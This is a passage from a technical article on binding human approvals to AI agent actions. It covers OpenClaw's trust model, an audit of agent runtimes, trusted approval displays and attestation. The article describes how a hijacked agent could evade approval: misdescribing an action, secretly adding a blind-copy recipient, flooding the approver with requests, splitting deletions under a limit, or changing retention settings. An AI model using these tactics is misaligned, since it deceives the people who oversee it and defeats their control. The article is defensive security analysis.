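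Scheduled jobs on the gateway's own machine have a stricter form of standing grant. It covers one agent, one job and one exact operation, and it stops matching if the command, directory or environment differs by a single byte. OpenClaw rechecks the grant at each use. The grant lasts until somebody revokes it, unless an administrator sets a lifetime in days. Nodes do not yet support these grants.

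### Who counts as a trusted operator

OpenClaw treats every caller that the gateway has authenticated as a trusted operator of that gateway. Pairing a node with the gateway extends the operator's powers to the node's machine. Pairing establishes only which node is connected and does not approve any particular command. Approvals reduce the risk of running something by accident, but OpenClaw states that they are "not a per-user auth boundary".

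OpenClaw supports one operator, or one team whose members trust each other, per gateway. Users who might attack each other need separate gateways, and preferably separate machines. OpenClaw closes vulnerability reports that assume hostile users on a shared gateway. It also lists the belief that the gateway needs a signature on every message to be secure as a common misreading of its design.

These assumptions suit someone who pairs a laptop with a gateway at home. The same person owns both machines, and a signature would help only if an intruder had already taken over the gateway. The assumptions suit the backup company less well, because it may want one employee to approve software updates and another to approve deletions. OpenClaw has named roles that limit what each teammate can do, but it describes them as guardrails for people who work together, and the gateway, not node-7, applies them.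 With separate gateways, one break-in would expose fewer servers, but each server would still depend on its own gateway.

### Can a node verify an approval without the gateway?

Node-7 can, by itself, compare a command with its allowlist, refuse all remote commands, and detect that a program has changed since its last check, but it cannot verify that Maria approved the deletion. When she chooses "Allow Once", her app sends the decision to the gateway, which forwards the approved request to the node. OpenClaw's documentation does not mention a signature from Maria's device or a store of approvers' keys on the node.

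Before version 2026.2.14, OpenClaw had a flaw that let clients with valid gateway credentials bypass the approval step for commands on nodes, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-28466*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23541* traces part of the problem to the node, which accepted the approval status it received through the gateway as sufficient. The fix protects against those clients, but an intruder who controls the gateway could presumably still report an approval that nobody gave.

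The node's own rules limit what such an intruder can do, but they are not fully independent of the gateway. If a node supports remote editing, administrators can change its rules through the gateway, so an intruder there may be able to loosen them. If the owner turns on automatic approval for "skills" (add-on instructions for agents), the node also allows programs from a list the gateway supplies.

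OpenClaw treats anyone who can change the gateway's stored state as a trusted operator. By default, an agent may run any command on the gateway's machine, so a hijacked agent might be able to change that state. Turning on approvals for node-7 is therefore of limited use unless the owner also restricts the agent on that machine, for example with a sandbox.

OpenClaw is only partly zero trust by the standard Rose and colleagues set out. It can check each command at run time on the machine the command will affect, and it does not treat a successful login as permission for a specific command. But the gateway remains inside the trusted zone. Of the three designs compared earlier, OpenClaw fits the first, in which nodes trust the dispatcher, although a node's local rules can restrict what the dispatcher may run.

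Much of what a stronger design needs already exists. Maria's app could sign a hash of the stored plan, and node-7 could verify the signature before launch, as long as the gateway could not change the node's list of approvers' keys.

### Three fields missing from OpenClaw's approvals

On 2 March 2026, GitHub published three advisories about details that OpenClaw's approvals for nodes did not cover. In each case, a genuine approval could authorise something the operator had not seen.

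GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026) concerns the replay between nodes mentioned earlier. Approvals did not include the target node, so an operator's approval for node-7 could also work on node-8 if both belonged to the same gateway. Since version 2026.2.23, OpenClaw has required every approval request for a node to include that node's identifier, and it refuses to run the command on any other node.

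In GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* (2026), OpenClaw did not always bind an approval to the command's environment. Version 2026.2.26 requires a binding that covers the arguments, the working directory, the agent and session, and a hash of the environment, and it refuses the command if the binding is missing or does not match. According to the advisory, most single-operator installations don't rely on these approvals, so their exposure was usually lower.

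That fix also removed the code that accepted approvals in an older format. Adding a field to the new format gives little protection if a verifier still accepts the old one, which lacks it. OpenClaw's new binding includes a version label, so the verifier can determine which fields an approval should contain.

According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-Q399-23R3-HFX4* (2026), OpenClaw's approvals also did not fix which executable would run when a command gave only a program's name. The operating system finds such a program by searching a list of directories, and the search could find a different file at launch than at approval. Since version 2026.3.1, OpenClaw has tied the approval to the program's real path.

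Such omissions are easy to miss in ordinary use, because the right command still runs on the right machine. OpenClaw also added tests for approvals that do not match the command when it made the environment fix. All three fixes make the approval more specific, but none lets the node verify who gave it.

### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Many developers build agents with a framework, or runtime, that can pause before a sensitive action and resume once somebody approves it. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues examined how ten runtimes handle this pause. They wrote a test program for each runtime and ran nine of the runtimes in isolated environments, replacing the language model with a script so that a model's choices could not affect the results. They only reviewed the code of the tenth, OpenClaw, because its main loop needs a real model.

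To measure binding, they tested two ways of changing an action after approval. In one, the change came from someone entitled to resume the paused run. In the other, it came from someone able to write to the database that stores the run. A runtime passed if it resisted both, was partial if it resisted only the first, and failed if the person resuming the run could change what was executed. They audited two approval mechanisms each in CrewAI and AutoGen, so the audit has twelve rows for ten runtimes. They could measure binding in eight of them:

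| Runtime and version | Binding | After the run's state is rolled back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Pass | The approved action runs again |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, code approval | Pass | AutoGen asks again |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | Pass | Not applicable |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Partial | The approved action runs again |
| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Fail | The approved action runs again |
| Agno 3.1.3 | Fail | The approved action runs again |
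| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Fail | The approved action runs again |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, pre-call hook | Fail, low severity | CrewAI asks again |

The OpenAI kit ties each approval to one call and its exact arguments, and rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ. When a run resumes, LangGraph and Agno use whatever arguments are in its stored state, and Pydantic AI takes them from a message history the caller supplies. In CrewAI, code that runs after the approval can still change the arguments.

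How much a failure matters depends on who can resume a run. If only a trusted service can, the company may never encounter the problem. But in a dispatch system, the dispatcher would normally resume the run, so an approval from one of the four failing runtimes would not protect node-7 from a compromised dispatcher.

In five rows, an approved action ran a second time after the researchers restored the run to an earlier state and resumed it. The runtimes had recorded the approval's use only in the run's state, so the rollback erased the record, much as restoring node-7 from a backup would. According to Kodathala and colleagues, these approvals had no nonce or expiry time of their own. The OpenAI kit passed the binding test and still ran the action twice, which is further evidence that the two protections are separate.

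The researchers judged from the code and documentation, not from an experiment, that no runtime produces an approval record that a third party could verify. The frameworks store approvals as unsigned values in the run's state, much like the database field that a workflow tool sets to "approved". The researchers marked 32 such judgments in the table and left them out of their counts.

They also reported that approval code inside an agent's own process is not independent of the agent, because an attacker who controls the process also controls the approval. They did not count this as a measurement either, because it follows from their definition of the threat.

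The audit's researchers wrote test procedures for the widely used Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor but did not run them because the products are proprietary. Another runtime, smolagents, has no built-in approval step to test. The researchers judged both binding and single use to be partial in OpenClaw 2026.10.3, which was released after all the fixes described above. They found that changes to a command after approval would not take effect, but OpenClaw matches standing approvals against the parsed arguments, not against a signed digest.

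Kodathala and colleagues built ASU and chose audit criteria that it meets. They did not contact the maintainers of the projects they criticised, who might have explained or disputed a result. Their finding that no runtime signs approvals is weak evidence about runtimes whose developers never set out to provide signatures. The binding and rollback results are stronger because each records what a program did, and the researchers have published their tests so others can repeat them.

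The results apply to the versions tested and may change with the next release, though an upgrade does not always fix a weakness. According to the audit, Arun Kumar's *Loopjacking* (2026) reported that approved actions could be changed before execution in Agno up to version 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues found the same weakness in 3.0.10 and in 3.1.3, the latest version they measured. By 3.1.3, Agno had stopped an approved call from running twice in the ordinary case, but not after a rollback.

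### Microsoft's toolkit, payment mandates and form prompts

Kodathala and colleagues also tested three approval designs that developers can use across different agents. Two tie an approval to a specific action, and the third records little more than the word "accept".

Microsoft (2026) presents its Agent Governance Toolkit as a layer that enforces policy on agents built with its own framework. In the tests, the toolkit's approval digest covered the whole action, so adding a recipient changed the digest, and the toolkit refused a command whose arguments had changed after approval. Each approval worked only once, and a language model's advice could not replace a required human approval. Kodathala and colleagues called the toolkit the strongest outside design they tested. Its weaknesses were the number-formatting mismatch described earlier and the lack of any limit on pending requests. The test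 program opened 50 at once, though the toolkit's design leaves such limits to the application.

However, the toolkit's approvals do not include the approver's signature. If the company used the toolkit in its dispatcher, node-7 could compare a command with the approved digest but would have to trust the dispatcher's record that Maria had approved it. According to *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a guide on a third-party site, the toolkit enforces its rules in Python middleware, not in the operating system, and its documentation recommends separate containers for stronger isolation. In Schrock's ranking, that is "standard" enforcement. To reach the "strong" level, the company would have to run the check on node-7 and add a signature that node-7 could verify.

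The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already has such a signature, on the mandates that the eBay study examined. In version 0.2.0, the code that checks these mandates rejected every binding attack that Kodathala and colleagues ran. AP2 stores an amount as a single whole number, so an agent can't add a second amount to cancel out the first. It identifies the payee by a merchant identifier, so a misleading name does not redirect the payment. The agent also cannot change a payee or currency that the user has fixed in advance.

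Developers using AP2 could still run into two problems. Its sample approval screen shows the name the merchant chose, while the mandate binds the merchant's identifier, so two different merchants can look the same to the user. A spending limit also covers a series of payments only if the developer stores and adds up the earlier ones; otherwise, two payments that each fit the budget can together exceed it. A signature on the mandate cannot solve this, because the total changes after the user signs. Enforcing the limit requires the same kind of durable, atomically updated record that node-7 keeps for its standing grants.

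The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools, which run as "servers". A server can ask the user a question through a form, a feature called elicitation. A developer might use such a form to request approval, but the answer is not tied to any action. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and both went ahead after the user accepted.

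MCP nevertheless passed the binding test in the audit, because the server keeps the arguments itself and neither the agent nor the person resuming the run can change them. This protects users who trust the server, but not users who need to check the server itself, since it both writes the approval question and decides what to do with the answer. If the company's dispatcher were an MCP server, it could ask Maria to approve one deletion and send node-7 a different one, and node-7 would have no record of what Maria approved to compare with the deletion it received.

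For sensitive requests, the MCP specification already directs developers to another mode, in which the server sends the user to a web page outside the client application. That page could show Maria the exact deletion and have her phone sign its digest for node-7 to verify. MCP does not provide the page, so the company would have to build it and keep it out of the dispatcher's control.

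## What can still go wrong when every check passes?

A deletion can pass all of node-7's checks and still be one that Maria never meant to approve. The checks establish that her key signed this exact payload and that nobody has used the approval before. They don't cover what she saw on her screen when she signed, or what the deletion triggers on other machines. An intruder who controls node-7 can skip the checks.

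### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, attackers took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, call it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded. The money was in a "cold wallet", which is kept offline, and at least three people had to approve each transaction. The signers believed they were making a routine transfer.

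The signers reviewed the transaction on a web page that the attackers had altered. The page came from the wallet's provider, Safe Wallet. According to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, it showed what appeared to be a legitimate transfer to the intended destination. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. By his account, reported in CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, the page showed the correct address, but the data changed when it went to the signing device.

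The signatures were genuine and covered the transaction that went through, so a node running the checks described so far would have accepted it. Requiring several signers did not help because they all relied on the same altered page, whereas the earlier calculation of how much a threshold helps assumed that approvers fail independently.

The signing devices might have revealed the change, but an analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on them. Securing Bybit's own servers would probably not have prevented the theft. According to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*, the security firm Sygnia traced the malicious code to Safe Wallet's infrastructure and had found no break-in at Bybit.

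### Building the display from the payload

Maria needs a display that trusted code builds from the exact payload her phone is about to sign. The agent and the dispatcher must not write any of it, except in a box that labels the text as theirs. For the backup deletion, the screen might look like this:

```
DELETE files on "node-7"
Tool:         delete_backups
Directory:    "/srv/backup"
Older than:   30 days
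Text from the agent (may be false): "Clearing temporary files"
```

If the dispatcher changes 30 to 3 before Maria sees the request, her screen shows 3. Node-7's digest comparison doesn't detect this change because it only catches changes made after she signs.

Kodathala and colleagues call ASU's version of this display the trusted card. The card's title lists every recipient, account, web address and path that the action affects. The card replaces invisible characters with visible markers so that an agent can't use them to push part of a command off the screen. Argument names that the agent chose appear in a separate section, where users can't mistake them for the card's own labels. The agent's explanation stays hidden until the user opens it.

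OpenClaw's approval card also makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of the text. MCP leaves these protections to the application that displays its forms. In one test, the MCP software passed on, unchanged, a message with hundreds of invisible characters.

The passkey on Maria's phone signs a hash without showing what it stands for, so she still depends on the program that displays the request. If the dispatcher supplies that program, an intruder in the dispatcher could deceive her as the attackers deceived Bybit's signers. The company should deliver the program to phones through a channel the dispatcher does not control. The program's supplier would still be a target, as Safe Wallet was. If Maria and Tom used programs from different suppliers, an attacker would have to alter both programs to deceive them both.

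### The European payment rule

European law requires a link between what customers see and what they approve when they pay online. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls this dynamic linking. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authorisation code must be specific to both. Any change to either invalidates the code, and the bank may accept each code only once. The bank must also prevent the displayed information from being altered between generating the code and the payer using it.

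The rule does not prescribe a technology. The European Commission mentions digital signatures and one-time passwords as possible solutions in the recitals, which explain the reasons for the law. An ordinary one-time password would not be enough, because it isn't tied to a particular payment.

The rule doesn't apply to a company's backup deletions, but it is a useful model for them. The main difference is that an amount and a payee describe a payment fairly well, whereas for a deletion Maria needs to see the directory, the age limit and the server.

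### How much a trusted display helps

Kodathala and colleagues tested ASU's card using tasks from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. They made 609 pairs, each combining an ordinary task with a harmful action that planted text might cause. In the main test, a simulated agent requested the harmful action while claiming to request the ordinary one. The approver saw either the agent's description or the trusted card.

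The approvers were also programs, and one compared the whole card with what the task required. The attack success rate against this approver fell from 0.54 with the agent's description to 0.03 with the trusted card. The remaining successes were all actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. The researchers treat this approver as better than any person, so the result is a best case.

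A second simulated approver believed the agent's text whenever it was on the screen. Attacks on this approver succeeded 54 per cent of the time with or without the card, because the card still included the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation reduced the rate to 5 per cent. For an irreversible deletion, it may be safer to leave the agent's text off Maria's screen.

The third approver overlooked details at rates the researchers had chosen, missing, for example, one in five changes to the part of an email address before the @ sign. When the agent described its actions honestly, attacks succeeded 6 per cent of the time with the full card. They succeeded 20 per cent of the time with a display that showed only the payee and the amount, partly because it left out an extra email recipient.

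Some deployed agents already send approval requests to a language model instead of a person, so the researchers tested 15 models from nine vendors on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled them. The models refused 30 per cent of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description, and 98 per cent when they saw the trusted card. The weakest model refused 90 per cent with the card.

In one of these tests, a user asked the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent did so but added a blind copy to another address and left this out of its description. All 15 models approved the request based on the description but refused it when they saw the card. Removing the agent's explanation from the card barely changed their decisions, so the models seem to have relied on the card's other fields.

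With the card, the models also refused 16 per cent of the harmless requests, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The researchers had put placeholders where the text of messages and reports would normally be, and in 88 of the 103 refusals the models objected to sending a placeholder. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2 per cent. The flaw can't explain the improvement on attacks, because the models would still have caught 92 per cent of them if every attack refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a failure.

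No human subjects took part, so the results don't show how often Maria would notice a false request. They are better evidence about automated reviewers, although there were only a few tests and the researchers wrote them by hand. A company that uses an AI reviewer should show it the payload, with or without the agent's account of it.

Using a separate phone also had almost no benefit in the experiments. A trusted card on the agent's own machine gave the same result in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the three exceptions came from standing grants. But the simulated attacker never controlled that machine's display, so the experiments could not measure protection against an altered screen, which the attackers used to deceive Bybit's signers.

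### Floods of requests

A hijacked agent can also keep sending requests until the approver makes a mistake. Without limits, this worked every time against the simulated approver that overlooked details. Kodathala and colleagues then turned on ASU's limits. The gateway allowed one pending request and six calls a minute in each session, merged identical requests, and locked the agent out after three refusals. The attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, depending on the test design.

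A simple calculation shows why limits leave so much risk. Suppose Maria wrongly approves one in five harmful requests, and the agent can make three attempts before the system locks it out. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

If a clearer display reduced her errors to one in twenty, the chance would fall to about 14 per cent. Allowing only one attempt would also help, but then refusing a single legitimate request would lock the agent out.

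The researchers could measure flooding in seven agent runtimes, and none of the seven limited the number of pending requests. In five of them, a single model turn produced 20 requests. A company that builds on one of these runtimes has to add its own limits.

Asking for fewer approvals makes each one easier to review, but lets more actions through unreviewed. In another simulation, the researchers assumed that each prompt made the approver more likely to accept the next one. Attacks succeeded 35 per cent of the time when the policy required approval for every action, and 62 per cent when it required none. When it required approval only for amounts and new payees, 31 per cent succeeded, but 25 of those percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of the policies changes with how strongly each prompt is assumed to affect the next decision.

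Standing grants also reduce the number of prompts. In a test where the agent tried to extend an earlier approval to a new recipient, offering grants cut the agent's success rate from 20 per cent to zero with an approver that overlooked details. With an approver that accepted 30 per cent of requests without reading them, grants raised the rate from 30 to 70 per cent, because accepting a grant unread also approved its later uses.

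### Effects that no field describes

Suppose a separate program mirrors /srv/backup to node-9, including deletions. Maria reads an accurate display and approves the deletion on node-7. A few minutes later, the same backups disappear from node-9. Node-7 ran exactly the payload she signed, but nothing in it referred to the mirror. In *Approval Laundering*, a working draft on one coding agent, Wang (2026) found that a token binding a call's recorded fields did little to reduce such differences between approved and actual effects.

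If the company knows about the mirror, it can include the mirror's settings in the payload and have the display warn Maria. This works only for effects that somebody has thought of, but a sandbox and narrow credentials can limit unforeseen ones.

For example, node-7 could run the deletion program in a sandbox that has no network access and allows writes only to /srv/backup. If a bug made the program delete too much, only files in that directory would be lost. The program could also run under an account that has no permission to change system settings or read other data.

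Neither measure would protect the copies on node-9, because the mirroring program runs outside the sandbox and has its own credentials. The company would have to restrict those credentials too, perhaps by letting the program add files on node-9 but not delete them. The sandbox also can't stop the deletion program from removing the wrong files inside /srv/backup, so node-7 still needs the approved payload to specify which files may be deleted.

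### An intruder on the node

An intruder with full control of node-7 can delete the local backups without an approval, replace the verifying program with one that accepts everything, and sign false records with the node's key. If node-7 supplies the list of files that match a request, the intruder can also change that list, so even a display that works correctly will show Maria false information before she signs. They still can't forge approvals for the other servers.

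Remote attestation lets another machine check what software node-7 has loaded. A typical version works like this:

1. While node-7 starts up, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it, and a protected chip records the hashes.
2. A separate machine, the verifier, sends node-7 a new random value.
3. The chip signs the recorded hashes together with the random value, using a key that node-7's software can't read.
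4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved software.
5. A service that depends on node-7 uses the result to decide whether to trust it.

If the intruder has replaced the verifying program and restarted node-7, the new program's hash won't match. The random value prevents node-7 from replaying a signed report from before the break-in.

A successful result shows that node-7 loaded approved software, but not that the software is free of flaws. An intruder may exploit a flaw in the running program without changing the recorded hashes. Monitoring what software does after it starts, as AEGIS does on a supercomputer, covers part of that gap. Das (2026) also points out in *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads* that attestation establishes nothing about properties that nobody measured or assessed. If the measurements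 omit node-7's list of approvers, somebody could add a name to it without affecting the result.

Attestation also doesn't show that anyone approved a particular action. Das gives the example of a machine that passes attestation and then runs an AI model. The model reads new data and proposes one action, then proposes another when circumstances change. The attestation result may still be valid, but it doesn't determine whether either action should go ahead.

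### Moving the decisive check to the resource

The company can limit an intruder on node-7 by not giving node-7 the means to delete backups. Suppose the backups are on a separate storage server and node-7 has no credential that permits deletion. To delete files, node-7 sends the storage server the command and Maria's approval, which names the storage server as its audience. The storage server runs the checks and deletes the files itself. An intruder who changes every program on node-7 still cannot produce Maria's signature.

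The individual Internet-Draft by Das describes a general version of this design. An action remains a proposal until it reaches the point where it would first take effect, which the draft calls the "Finality Sink". The check at that point can require a recent attestation result as well as permission for the exact action. Verifying a machine's attestation can be slow, so the system can do it in advance and store the result to keep the check on each action quick.

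Das also outlines a small test system for payments. An automated validator examines the attestation result and the proposed payment, then signs a permission containing the payment's digest. A gateway checks the digest and accepts the permission only once, as node-7 does with Maria's approval. Das does not claim any published code or measured results for this system in the September 2026 version of the draft. Software signs the permission, so the backup company would still need to require Maria's signature.

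Some storage services can't verify such approvals. For these, a separate credential service could hold the deletion credential and release it only after checking Maria's approval and node-7's attestation result. The credential should permit only the approved deletion and expire within minutes. If it gave access to the whole store, an intruder on node-7 could wait for a genuine approval, obtain the credential and delete everything. In SUDP, described earlier, the custodian avoids this risk by keeping the credential, performing the operation and returning only the result.

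Das warns that this arrangement fails if there is another way to reach the resource. An old administrator password stored on node-7 would provide one. An intruder who controls the storage server could also delete the backups without an approval. But it is easier to protect one machine that only stores backups than 200 servers that run many different programs.

### Stolen approver keys

If a thief can use Maria's key, node-7 can't distinguish the thief's approvals from hers. Keeping the key inside her phone and requiring a second approver both reduce this risk. But until the company withdraws the key, the thief can approve anything she could.

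The European Commission requires payment firms to watch for misuse during this period. Their monitoring must take into account lists of stolen credentials, the amount of each payment, known kinds of fraud and signs of malicious software. The backup company could similarly flag an approval made with Maria's key at four in the morning for a server she has never dealt with.

It could also email her whenever somebody uses her key, and wait an hour before any irreversible deletion so that she can cancel. The delay would slow urgent work, and would not help if she was asleep.

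Malicious software on the phone is harder to deal with, because it can alter the display and wait for Maria to enter her own PIN. ASU's threat model assumes this does not happen. The European rule requires payment firms to reduce the risk when customers approve payments on a device they also use for other things. The measures must include separate secure environments for running the software, ways to ensure nobody has altered it, and ways to limit the harm if somebody has. The company could instead give Maria a device with its own screen that she uses only for approvals.

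### Harmful actions that someone knowingly approves

Maria may understand exactly what a deletion will do and approve it anyway, perhaps because she mistakenly believes another copy exists or because she wants to harm the company. Node-7 would be right to accept her approval, since she is entitled to give it. Kodathala and colleagues exclude this case from ASU's threat model too.

A second approver can catch an honest mistake, and sabotage would then require an accomplice. The storage server can also enforce a rule that approvers can't override, such as always keeping the seven newest backups. Somebody must be able to change that rule when the company's needs change. The company should give that power to people who don't approve deletions, though it still has to trust them.

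### Large actions split into small ones

Companies often require approval only for actions above a certain size, and an agent can avoid the requirement by splitting a large action into smaller ones. If Maria must approve any deletion of more than 100 files, the agent can delete 1,000 files in 20 commands of 50, each of which complies with the policy.

The remedy is to limit the total as well as each action. In ASU's tests, splitting a payment succeeded every time without a limit on the total and never with one. ASU's default policy allows five actions or 200 US dollars in ten minutes, counting everything a user's agents do except reading data. Going over the limit requires a new approval, and a standing grant is not enough.

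An agent can still spend a large total under a limit that resets with time by spreading out its payments. There are 144 ten-minute periods in a day, so an agent that stayed just within ASU's limit could spend up to $28,800 a day if no other rule stopped it. Under the European Commission's rules, the total resets after full authentication, however much time has passed. A bank may skip full authentication for an online payment of up to €30 only if the customer's earlier payments since the last full authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

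The company could likewise count the files that agents have deleted since Maria last approved one of their requests. All 200 servers would have to share the count, as with standing grants.

The count also has to include indirect ways of deleting files. If the agent is allowed to change the backup settings without approval, it could reduce the retention period from 30 days to 3, and the nightly clean-up job would then delete the backups without a deletion command from the agent. The company should require Maria's approval for that setting as well.
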